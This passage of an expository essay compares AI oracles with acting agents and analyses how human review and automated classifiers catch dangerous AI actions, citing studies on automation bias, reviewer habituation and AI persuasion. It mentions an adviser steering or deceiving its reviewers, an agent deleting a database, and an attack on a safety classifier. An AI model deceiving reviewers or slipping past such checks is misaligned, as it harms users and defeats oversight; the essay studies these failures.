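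They reply that where the agency is matters more than whether the whole system contains any. They want it in separate code that people can read, while the predictor stays honest, and they accept that the combined system may be an agent. This answers the philosophical complaint well, because a rule against rewarding consequences can be strict even if agency comes in degrees, just as a speed limit doesn't need a sharp line between slow and fast, but a buyer still has to examine the whole installation.

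### Choosing what to ask

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle would generally be safer than an AI that was free to act, but still potentially dangerous. As Mattsson and colleagues summarise their view, isolation offers little assurance if the system's aims conflict with those of its users. They also advised users to prefer questions whose answers they can check and whose consequences they can reverse, which requires no new theory of training.

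Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be beyond every computer in the world, but anybody with a laptop can instantly check an oracle's proposed factors by multiplying them. This check works regardless of how the oracle found the factors or what it was trying to achieve. Most useful questions have answers that are easier to find, harder to check, or both.

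| Question | Can people check the answer first? | Can they undo the result? |
|---|---|---|
| What are the factors of this number? | Yes, by multiplying | There is nothing to undo |
| Which bus timetable would cut waiting times? | Partly, with a month's trial | Yes |
| How likely is this bank to fail? | No | Not once depositors have ruined it |
| Should we release a gene that wipes out a species of mosquito? | Only partly | Probably not |

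Armstrong and O'Rourke add another test, which is whether the best answer stays the same once people know it. Publishing the bank's chance of failure changes that chance, whereas a number's factors stay the same whoever knows them. They also suggest a way to judge advice that has no obvious right answer. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list, a funder can pay for that project and another chosen at random, then compare the results. This costs an extra grant and must be repeated many times to be informative, but it gives the funder independent evidence about the oracle.

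These rules exclude many of the questions that would make an oracle most valuable. Nobody can check a fifty-year economic strategy in advance, and a country that follows one cannot recover the lost time if it fails. People can sometimes replace such a question with smaller ones, though this gives them more work. Instead of asking whether to quarantine a district, the duty officer could ask which of the night's laboratory records is most likely to be wrong, then call the laboratory to check it.

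## When human review of advice works and when it fails

By calling the laboratory, the duty officer gets evidence that did not come from the software. In the earlier example, there was an 80 per cent chance that the outbreak was real. Suppose the laboratory's staff would confirm a real outbreak 95 per cent of the time and mistakenly confirm a false one 5 per cent of the time. If they confirm the infections, the chance of an outbreak rises to about 99 per cent. If they don't, it falls to

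0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17 per cent

If she rereads the software's report instead, the chance stays at 80 per cent, because the report would look just as convincing if it were based on last year's test file as it would if it were based on real patients.

The call helps only if the officer has time to wait for an answer, can recognise an odd one, has the authority to refuse the quarantine and won't be punished for refusing. If she refuses and people die, investigators will ask why she overruled the software. If she signs and the alarm is false, she can say she followed the software's advice. She may therefore sign even when she thinks the alarm is probably false. Reviewers at the software company that told its engineers to double their merged changes within a year had a similar but milder reason to approve.

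### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A proof, like the factors of a large number, is easier to check than to find. If somebody writes it in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, often within minutes. The reviewer still has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted. For example, a proof that a train will never exceed its speed limit is useless if somebody entered the limit in miles per hour and the train measures its speed in kilometres per hour.

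An economic plan is much harder to check. Suppose an oracle recommends that a government abolish its tariffs over ten years and predicts that incomes will rise by a tenth. Officials can check the arithmetic and the sources, but they can't observe the same decade both with and without tariffs. By the time the results arrive, a war or a change in the oil price may explain them equally well. Comparing the prediction with the officials' own economic model would only give them a second forecast they can't check.

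Software falls between the two. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years at the turn of a century. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a trade, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days instead of following the actual calendar. Across four models from three AI families, detection of planted bugs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the family and on how hard the convention was to infer from the code. The experiments used only five functions each, so the exact rates mean little, but a reviewer who has never seen the insurer's rules cannot know that 365 is wrong, however carefully she reads the code.

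*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A person who can't judge an answer has little basis for rejecting it, so human review is weakest where people most need it.

### The arithmetic of rare catastrophes

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of harmful recommendations that she rejects. Suppose an oracle makes a million recommendations a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, so that there are ten catastrophic ones in an average year. If the catch rate is c, the average number that get through is

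m = 10 × (1 − c)

and, if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − e^(−m)

Suppose an oracle AI gives ten pieces of bad advice in an average year. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, one gets through in an average year, and the chance of at least one getting through in a given year is 63 per cent. Catching 99 per cent lowers that yearly chance to about 10 per cent, but the chance over ten years is still 63 per cent. To keep the yearly chance below 1 per cent, the reviewer must catch 99.9 per cent.

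She will also stop some harmless recommendations. If she wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, she will make about 10,000 needless stops a year and only nine or ten justified ones. About 999 in 1,000 stops will therefore be mistakes, and the people whose work she stops will come to expect this. She can catch more catastrophes by rejecting whatever looks slightly odd, but nearly all the extra rejections will fall on harmless recommendations. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every catastrophe but be of no use. Reviewing a million recommendations at ten minutes each would also take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time jobs, so no single person could do it.

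If either of two reviewers can stop a recommendation, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the catastrophic ones, only 1 per cent get past both. But reviewers who trained together and read the same summary tend to miss the same things, so adding a second one helps less. The table's last row assumes a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, the same as for the five judges in the earlier example.

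| Reviewers | Catastrophic recommendations missed in an average year | Chance of at least one | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, catching 90% | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |
| One, catching 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Two independent, each catching 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 19,900 |
| Two who mostly share errors, each catching 90% | 0.79 | 55% | 12,300 |

The second reviewer in the last row lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 63 to 55 per cent, and she could help even less. Suppose nine of the ten catastrophic recommendations are so blatant that every reviewer rejects them, and the tenth is so subtle that none does. Each reviewer then has a catch rate of 90 per cent, but even a hundred reviewers would let the tenth through.

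### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for themselves, a tendency that psychologists call *automation bias*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals. People with this bias follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine does not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as is the case for most duty officers.

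Later experiments with doctors measured how much damage wrong advice does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

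*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could ignore the AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

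That average includes three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If those doctors matched the first group's 90.5 per cent on the sound cases, they were right in about 62 per cent of the flawed ones, since the average of 90.5 and 62 is about 76. By this estimate, they often resisted the bad advice, but far less often than the arithmetic above requires. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

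Evidence from ordinary clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, and the two groups of doctors did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. The doctors were apparently not just copying the chatbot, but they might have produced the same result by ignoring it. The comparison also does not test whether they would have caught a dangerous error.

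Doctors can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those who could use a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

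*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

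Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate this.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. People who do little better than a coin toss, as on hotel reviews, can't tell, so they sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. If this explanation is right, human review will add less as advisers improve, and it will work worst when an oracle is far more capable than its readers.

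These experiments mostly measure average performance, however, while a safety reviewer's job is to prevent disasters. A reviewer who wrongly rejects four good recommendations but stops one that would have killed thousands is worth employing, even though she lowers the system's accuracy. The results are a strong argument against using human review to raise the average accuracy of a machine that already outperforms the reviewers, but a weaker one against giving humans a veto to prevent disasters, because few of the experiments included anything like a disaster.

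### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents ask for permission often, so their users' responses are a large record of how people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts, which is more revealing than the approval rate alone. They may be reading plans and clicking through commands, although people also reject plans for reasons of taste, which seldom apply to a single command.

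Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which even new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions.

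To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, more than eight of the ten catastrophic recommendations in the example above would get through in an average year.

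Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, an automated check that can block a command before it runs. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's. This suggests, though from a small number of refusals, that the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Adding the testers therefore raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

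Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, so its figures need independent confirmation. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. Data from real use also favoured the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

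*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change over time in people who review code written by AI agents. Between reviewers' earliest and latest experience with agents, their approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not just become more lenient in general. The paper acknowledges that reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents' code was good, but argues that the drop in comments suggests habit as well. Either explanation is worrying if review is meant to catch rare disasters, because even reviewers who are right to expect that almost every change is fine will pay less attention to a disastrous one.

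*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more hopeful finding, also from Anthropic. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they have stopped judging every step and instead watch for trouble. That may be a better use of their attention when the work is slow and easy to undo, but it would not have helped the company whose agent deleted its entire database in nine seconds.

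### When the adviser argues its case

A reviewer with doubts may ask the adviser to explain its advice. Any tendency to steer people that it learned in training could then affect her through the explanation, and AI systems are now very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

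The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, an AI persuaded people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

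The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the reader thought the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

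The experts in these experiments were persuaders, and their audience was ordinary survey participants, so the results don't show that an AI could argue an epidemiologist out of her judgement about an epidemic. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI to persuade, which the makers of an honest oracle would not do.

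Among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop would be somewhat reassuring in an election, where people may have months to change their minds again, but the duty officer signs the order the same day. She would be safer using a long explanation as a list of things to check than as a reason to agree.

### Losing the skill to disagree

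Reviewers may also lose skill because they use the machine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already done more than 2,000 examinations.

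Nobody assigned the examinations to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Even so, such a loss would matter a great deal for review, because a doctor can catch an adenoma the AI missed only by finding it herself. If she gradually loses that ability, she can still read the screen and press the button, and neither she nor her hospital may notice the change while the AI works well.

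### Petrov and the Patriot crews

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites when the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew fired, killing both men aboard the jet. In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

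The comparison below uses the Tornado case, which a British board of inquiry investigated, and Petrov's own later interviews.

| Condition | Petrov | The Patriot crew |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Other operators saw no missiles, and a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five | The jet's identification signal did not register, and missing equipment limited the crew's view of the airspace |
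| Competence | An engineer who knew that the system was new and distrusted it | Trained, but on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms |
| Time | Several minutes | About one minute |
| Authority to refuse | He could report a false alarm | They could hold their fire |
| Cost of wrongly refusing | His superiors would lose minutes of warning | The crew themselves might die |

Both Petrov and the Patriot crew had the authority to disagree with the machine, and a law that requires a human decision can guarantee that much. But Petrov also had more time, better evidence and a better understanding of how his system might fail. Waiting also seemed less dangerous for him than for the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was coming at them. If he had been wrong, ground radar would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, and other people still stood between his report and any launch.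 According to the board, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change.

Enemy missiles were also rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later noted that Patriots had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the main month of fighting, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of those missiles, even a tiny misclassification rate was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft.

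These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often reviewers catch errors, because people remember them for how they ended. Petrov later put his odds of being right at about 50-50. A more obedient officer might have passed the warning on, and a less lucky one with the same doubts might have been wrong. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to use their own judgement.

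### What improves review

People who favour advisers can reply that most of these reviewers had poor working conditions, and that better conditions would improve review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides some evidence for this. In its trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases, three of which had errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the lights.

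The lights probably helped by giving doctors evidence from outside the model that wrote the advice. Explanations from the same model have a poorer record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the duty officer's case, a fuller account of last year's test file would only have made the outbreak seem more real. But the three models behind a light can make the same error as the adviser, and a doctor who sees green may then look less carefully than she would have without a light.

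Another improvement is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists alternatives to repeated yes-or-no prompts. People can review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, and redirect the agent while it is working. The agent can also point out which actions are irreversible and where it is unsure. Amazon's service for building agents already lets developers choose between asking for a simple confirmation and handing control back to a person, who can change the details or add information.

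People rejected 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands, which suggests that they take larger decisions more seriously. They also have more time for each decision when there are fewer to make. In the example of a million recommendations, suppose a filter sent people only 10,000, including all ten catastrophic ones. At ten minutes each, one person could review these in a working year, whereas reviewing all million would take a hundred. But reviewers couldn't catch a catastrophic recommendation that the filter had wrongly cleared, however good they were, so the filter would have to catch at least as large a share of them as people want the whole system to catch.

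Automated filters can improve quickly. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it and cut its miss rate on the attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. That is lower than the miss rate of any human reviewers reported above, but it would still let through about two catastrophic recommendations every three years.

Written requirements also help, by replacing part of a reviewer's judgement with a check. If an insurer writes down how its contracts count days, a programmer or a program can test the code against that rule. A health department could require two laboratories to confirm a pathogen before any quarantine, which would have stopped the false alarm even if nobody had been suspicious. Such rules cover only the failures that someone anticipated.

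A natural remedy for declining skill is regular practice without the machine, as airlines require of pilots in simulators. The Polish clinics did not test whether such practice would have prevented the decline.

An operator can find out how good its reviewers are by slipping harmless test cases into their work, as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who catches 99 per cent of cases has only a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. An unbroken run of 300 is therefore good evidence that her catch rate is at least 99 per cent. Showing that it is at least 99.9 per cent would take an unbroken run of about 3,000. The test cases would also have to be as hard to recognise as the real dangers, and the people testing the reviewers may not know how to write such cases if the adviser is much more capable than they are.

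## Weighing faster benefits against a higher risk of extinction

An operator may never be able to prove that its reviewers catch 99.9 per cent of dangerous recommendations, but many decisions are worth reviewing at a much lower catch rate. Suppose an action has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. It brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't. Taking it at once has an expected value of

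0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose a reviewer looks at the action first and always stops it if it is unsafe, but the delay cuts the gain to 8. A stopped action gains and loses nothing, so the expected value is 0.95 × 8, or 7.6, and the review is worth the delay. If the reviewer catches only a share c of unsafe actions, the expected value is

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × (1 − c) × 100 = 2.6 + 5c

This is more than 4.5 only if c is above 38 per cent. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 per cent, and at that rate review would be worth about 3.3, less than no review. A check that caught 89 per cent, as Anthropic's classifier did, and caused no delay would be worth about 9, more than a perfect but slow reviewer.

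These calculations assume that nobody rejects a safe action by mistake. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of unsafe actions can also reject up to about a third of the safe ones before her review does more harm than good.

When the possible loss is larger, a reviewer can catch fewer unsafe actions and still improve on acting at once, but she must catch more of them before the action is worth taking. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, acting at once is worth −40.5, and a reviewer who catches 4 per cent of unsafe actions improves on that. She must catch about 85 per cent before the reviewed action is better than doing nothing. A company that only compares review with acting at once could therefore adopt a process that is worse than leaving the system off.

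### The value of waiting for information

Checking an action in advance is most valuable when the action cannot be undone. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, mainly in connection with nature conservation. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered choices such as whether to clear land when its value if left alone is still unknown. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that analysts usually compare clearing a forest now with preserving it forever, and omit the option of keeping it for now and deciding later.

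Suppose farming the land would be worth 60 now and 60 later. The standing forest is worth 10 now. There is a 40 per cent chance that researchers will find a medicine in it, which would make it worth 200 later. Otherwise, it will still be worth 10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Preserve it forever | 10 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 96 |
| Wait, then clear it only if there is no medicine | 10 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 126 |

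Waiting has the highest average value, followed by clearing and then preserving. The OECD chapter defines the *quasi-option value* as the advantage of waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which is 6 here. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, instead measures how much the information is worth to an owner who has left the forest standing, which is 126 − 96, or 30. By this measure the value can never be negative, because an owner who learns something is free to ignore it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the table uses plain averages.

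Waiting is useful only if the owner will learn something. If nobody will ever search the forest for medicines, waiting is worth at most 96, and the owner should clear the forest now. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where postponing action avoids spending that can't be recovered but lets the damage grow. The option's value varies in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica found it much less important than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. A small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake found that the chance to learn more before committing made up over three quarters of what people would pay.

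In the single decision above, perfect review raises the expected value from 4.5 to 7.6 because it provides information before an irreversible step. If people could undo the harm at a loss of 5, acting at once would have an expected value of 9.25, and review would reduce it.

### Comparing an agent with an adviser

A choice between two systems covers all the decisions they will ever make. Let V be the value of the future that people would have without either system, B the benefit that a system adds, and p the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at any time while it runs. The letter A stands for a system that acts and O for one that only advises. If a catastrophe destroys both V and B and leaves nothing, the expected values are

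acting: (1 − p_A)(V + B_A)

advising: (1 − p_O)(V + B_O)

Acting is better when

(1 − p_O)(B_A − B_O) > (p_A − p_O)(V + B_A)

The left side is the extra benefit from acting, multiplied by the chance that the adviser would not cause a catastrophe. The right side is the extra chance of catastrophe, multiplied by everything a catastrophe would destroy (V + B_A). Dividing the left side by V + B_A gives the *tolerable extra risk*, the largest extra chance of catastrophe at which acting is still the better choice.

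If V is 100, B_A is 30, B_O is 20 and p_O is 1 per cent, the tolerable extra risk is 0.99 × 10 / 130, or 7.6 percentage points. The table shows how much this figure changes if more is at stake, or if advice brings nearly all of the benefit.

| Value at stake | Advice brings 20 of the 30 | Advice brings 29 of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| V = 100 | 7.6 points | 0.8 points |
| V = 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

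Larger benefits from AI raise the tolerable extra risk only up to a limit, which depends on the share of the benefits that advice would miss. If advice captures nine tenths of the benefits an agent would bring, the tolerable extra risk is always below 10 percentage points, even if the benefits are a million times greater than V. This counts against the argument, sometimes made by advocates of agents, that the benefits of AI are large enough to justify almost any risk.

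Raising p_O from 1 to 5 per cent lowers the threshold only slightly, from 7.6 to 7.3 points. It has a much greater effect on whether an agent exceeds the threshold, because the threshold applies to the gap between p_A and p_O, which shrinks by 4 points if p_A stays the same. An adviser may be almost as dangerous as an agent if its answers deceive its readers or its reviewers approve everything, and in that case the delay gives little protection.

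### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed argument for accepting a high risk. He counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, and he starts by measuring value in years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might develop treatments that keep everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

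(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain, and would be 33 per cent if success added only 20 years. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The inequality for agents and advisers gives the same answer if V is 40, B_A is 1,360, and both B_O and p_O are zero. The threshold is so high because B_O is zero. Bostrom compares launching now with never launching, so the alternative brings none of the extra years. An adviser could presumably find many of the same treatments, and people would then have to test and produce them.

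Bostrom does not compare agents with advisers, but his formula for a delayed launch makes the comparison easy. The figures in the next table are an adaptation and not his own results. Suppose an adviser carries no risk and brings the same long lives, but t years later than the agent. Its expected value in years of life is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40)

The first term is the years people live while they wait for the treatments, and the second is the long lives of those who survive until the treatments arrive. Setting the sum equal to (1 − x) × 1,400 and solving for x gives the highest risk at which the agent is still better.

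| Delay caused by advising | Tolerable risk from the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 11.4% |
| 10 years | 21.5% |
| Forever | 97.1% |

For short delays, the tolerable risk is roughly the share of people who would die while waiting. Bostrom's formula uses the same constant risk of death for everyone, so 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of a world population of more than 8 billion. At that rate, the tolerable risk is about 0.8 per cent for a one-year delay and 4 per cent for a five-year delay.

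Discounting gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive. At 3 per cent a year, it lowers Bostrom's threshold for launching now instead of never from 97 to about 44 per cent, since most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The threshold for a one-year delay stays at 2.4 per cent. Launching now and launching a year later both lead to the same long lives, so discounting those lives hardly changes the choice.

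### Waiting for safer systems

Delay can also give researchers time to make a system safer. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk of launching falls by a fixed percentage each year, and people launch when another year of ordinary deaths would outweigh the benefit of the added safety. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, his formula gives these results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
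|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is slow, waiting brings too little benefit to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is finished soon and a long wait is unnecessary.

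Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds a version with safety tests, in which the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent. People can learn little from a single pass about which of the two they have, but a series of failures is a clear warning. The best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't.

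People could use the system as an adviser during such a pause, so they would get some of the benefits early and lose less by waiting. Bostrom mentions a related possibility, in which specialised applications produce an effective treatment for ageing without full deployment. He suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, they might sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years, because waiting that long would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years would today.

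He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly before a launch, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. But trials would delay an agent's treatments as much as an adviser's, unless the agent could predict a treatment's effects well enough to make trials unnecessary.

### Whose lives count

About 170,000 people die each day, so about 5 million die during a month's delay. No AI system could prevent all of these deaths, but a policy that prevented a few per cent of them would still save more people than most wars kill. Supporters of human review cannot dismiss these deaths just because they would also happen without AI.

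Delay also affects people unequally. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying this year should accept an extinction risk of nearly 5 per cent to avoid a one-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old should accept almost none. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

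Someone might object that people who reach 70 have already had full lives, so the interests of the young should count for more. Bostrom answers that the main reason people value old age less is the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

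A stronger objection is that the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can more generally stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple comparison would then also favour killing 97 people in every 100 for certain, so long as the other three lived for more than 1,400 years, and almost everyone would reject that. A defender can say that killing people on purpose is worse than exposing them to a risk, and Bostrom offers the calculation only as a starting point. Still, extinction seems worse than those certain deaths in at least one way, because it would leave no survivors to have children.

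Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, takes those later generations into account. He estimates that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars, each able to support 10 billion people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. However, because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

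On this *impersonal* view, which counts everyone who might ever live, the largest extra risk worth accepting to avoid a one-year delay is about one in a billion, compared with 2.4 per cent on the person-affecting view. Bostrom's two papers are consistent, because the earlier one says that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

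Few people fully accept either view. Many doubt that we have any duty to create happy people, or that anyone will ever settle another galaxy. But if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, even somebody who values a possible future life at a thousandth of a present one would tolerate very little risk.

The best argument for speed is that waiting may itself risk extinction. Suppose wars and engineered diseases have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful AI agent would remove that danger. A year's delay would then carry a 0.1 per cent risk of losing the whole future, so the extra risk worth accepting to avoid that delay rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. An AI adviser might also help prevent wars and diseases, which would lower the acceptable risk.

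### Income, longer lives and the limits of growth

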